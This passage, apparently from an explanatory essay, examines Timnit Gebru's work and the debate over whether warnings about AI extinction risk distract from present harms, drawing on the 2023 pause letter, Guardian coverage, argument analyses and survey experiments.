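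Her case is strongest for languages with little text online and for jobs such as medical transcription, where an invented sentence can hurt someone. Sefala's map also supports her case, because the researchers covered a whole country on a small budget, while an American conservation group spent $1.3 million mapping an area about a seventh the size. But Gebru goes too far in calling large general models a source of "subpar tools". In 2026, language models solved open problems in mathematics that no specialised program had solved. A model built for one task also cannot help with tasks that nobody anticipated.

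### The award and the book

On 30 September 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize created in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. The foundation chose her and three other recipients from 200 nominations in 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). In its *2026 Announcement* (2026), Right Livelihood honours her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency". The praise for her technology fits Sefala's map better than the federation, which Gebru had described as an idea.

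Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, is due from Simon & Schuster in the United States on 16 February 2027 and from Verso in Britain on 2 March. She calls it "a memoir & manifesto" that argues for technology serving people's communities.

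## The critics who call extinction warnings a distraction

Two months before the Guardian published its interview with Gebru, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose authors later denounced the letter. The signers called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing safety rules that independent auditors would check. It also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks on synthetic material, which Bender and colleagues had suggested in 2021.

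The dangers in the letter ranged from near-term ones, such as propaganda and lost jobs, to more remote ones, such as "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, including Elon Musk, and the institute's count later reached 31,810. A few early signatures were fake, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

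The paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They blamed the harms of AI on "people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the institute's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also denied that the race to build larger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", a point Gebru repeated to the Guardian in May. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization". Longtermists hold that shaping the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and their critics object that this neglects people alive today.

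Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* names the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. He said that citing researchers "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence".

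That defence fails for the Stochastic Parrots paper. The footnoted sentence is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", but "Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models work without any reference to meaning. Mitchell overstated her case too, since the letter does mention propaganda and jobs, though not biased decisions, exploited labour or emissions.

Many signers shared the critics' concerns. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of them for Communications of the ACM and found that many were not mainly worried about existential risk and did not expect a pause. The signers talked about convincing falsehoods, lost jobs, the power of large companies and the abusive conditions in which people label training data.

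In May 2023 a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it, with more than 350 others. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. A commentary in Fortune (2023) objected that a risk can affect a whole society without threatening its existence, as social media has done. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had already said that the pause letter, by dwelling on hypothetical risks, "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

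### The Guardian on both sides

According to PC Gamer, the Guardian reported the cited researchers' criticism of the pause letter. The newspaper later reported the views of both camps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports that Dan Milmo wrote for it shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. One, published on 24 October, was headlined "AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis, says Google DeepMind chief". Hassabis, the DeepMind chief, wanted an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments.

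Five days later, The Guardian published "AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses, warns expert". The expert was Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, which sells language models. Swoboda and colleagues note that he used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. They add that people who warn of extinction are often just as loose with their terms.

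Two other Guardian articles took up the critics' case. According to Horváthová's *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), the novelist Stephen Marche called talk of extinction "silly" and "a distraction" in an opinion piece of 15 May 2023. He argued that such talk works as advertising because it wins technology companies credibility and investors' money. Yet he ended by calling AI an "alien" that even its engineers do not fully understand, which makes it harder to be confident about what it cannot do. On 31 October, Johana Bhuiyan reported how the government's emphasis on apocalyptic risk could help AI businesses.

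Scholars picked these articles to illustrate their arguments, so the articles cannot show which side got more space in the Guardian. Horváthová collected 196 articles from 33 British newspapers, published in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and found that most mentioned existential risk only in passing. Of the five she analysed closely, only Marche's questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. She chose the five herself, and says openly that she opposes the focus on distant dangers.

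Broader counts of news coverage give a mixed picture. A study of British headlines from early 2023, which Horváthová cites, put 37% of them under "impending danger", a label that could cover more than extinction. Only 13% were about positive uses, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. But in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied outlets in six countries, including Britain, between 2022 and 2024 and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage, which is not what we would expect if extinction was crowding present harms out of the news.

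### Four claims about distraction

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blogs and interviews. It begins with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
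- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that does not exist yet.

Another premise is that these effects, if real, distract from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if they are true.

Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Their explanation is simpler, but talk of enormously powerful machines may also have attracted investors. Horváthová notes that during the dot-com boom, investors would fund virtually anything that declared a link to the internet.

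Executives were already prominent in the debate before the extinction letters. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that, over eight months of 2018, a third of articles about AI in six British outlets relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Swoboda and colleagues write that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. AI executives disagree among themselves. Gomez called doomsday talk a distraction, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted attention on current problems.

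There is little evidence either way on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, and that the company took the feature offline. But a company has little choice after such a public embarrassment. They also give a more telling example, whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. These allegations suggest that the company wanted less talk of danger of any kind.

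Politicians have continued to deal with present harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The critics' best example of a distraction is the British summit, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, but biased software and exploited data workers are global problems too.

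Even if all four effects were real, work on present harms would not necessarily suffer, because concern about one danger can draw attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from a dataset might do nothing to prevent extinction. But they conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The institute has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but readers can check the examples for themselves. A bigger weakness is that none of the four effects concerns research. Critics also fear that grants and talented people go to work on existential risk instead of present harms, a concern the paper addresses only briefly.

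### What the headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not fit them to the results. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

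Each participant either saw no headlines or read five headlines with their opening text. Depending on the group, all five were about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

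The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they adjusted the p-values to account for chance results. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
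| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

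The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and in the first experiment the headlines also raised concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold. The drop disappeared in the third experiment, but that one had no British participants, so some doubt remains about the Guardian's home readers. The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed. Participants also read five headlines just once, which is a weak substitute for months of news.

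AI researchers, too, worry more about other things than extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%. But several of the Stochastic Parrots paper's subjects also ranked low, with bias at 4.5% and environmental harm at 1.3%. Because the question was about researchers' greatest worry, the answers don't show how seriously they take other risks.

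### Money and laws

Public concern about present harms could hold steady while money and laws went elsewhere. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a foundation has a limited budget and a parliament has time for only so many bills.

Swoboda and colleagues base their argument about funding on an analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that funders continued to support AI ethics organisations and that public interest in the subject grew or held steady. The Ford Foundation approved two grants to DAIR after the pause letter, which fits his finding. Ethics groups might still have received more without the extinction warnings, but nobody has measured that.

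The pause letter seems to have helped efforts to regulate existing systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, it prompted twelve members of the European Parliament to call for rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The institute was reporting its own success, so it had reason to play up the letter's effect. In October 2023 it also joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in asking for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

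### Gebru on regulatory capture

Gebru objects as much to the people giving the warnings as to the warnings. At a conference in June 2023, she questioned the credibility of people who put money into AI companies and then warned that AI might destroy humanity. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements' idea of "AI safety" has roots in the utopian and apocalyptic visions of early eugenicists, and that billionaires who support the movements pay for much of the work. This history may explain why the idea of AI-caused extinction attracts certain people, but it doesn't establish whether the idea is true.

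By 2026 she described the warnings as a lobbying strategy. The day after she received the Right Livelihood Award, she accused Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that claims of existential risk are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

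The companies' behaviour gives her some support. No leading laboratory joined the pause, and Altman and Hassabis went on building the systems whose risks they had compared to nuclear war. The climate panel, which Hassabis used as his model for an international body, has no power to regulate anyone.

But many people who warn of extinction want outside regulation of AI companies. The signers of the pause letter asked for regulators, outside audits and liability, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Newsom vetoed the California bill on catastrophic risk partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, so a law inspired by such fears doesn't necessarily help the industry. Swoboda and colleagues also think scaring the public would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation. Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of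 AI without considering the effect on the company. Companies may well exploit fear of extinction, as Gebru says, but that would not make the fear unfounded.

### How hypothetical the risk is

The philosopher Huw Price argues that critics demand too much evidence before they take extinction risk seriously. His principle in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With eight billion people at stake, even a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

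One could object that this reasoning could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a vast disaster with a tiny probability, but Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Such figures are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, they far exceed Price's limit. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* lists Price among the pause letter's signers, so he is not neutral. His argument is a good reason to study existential risk, but it does not show how to divide money between that and present harms.
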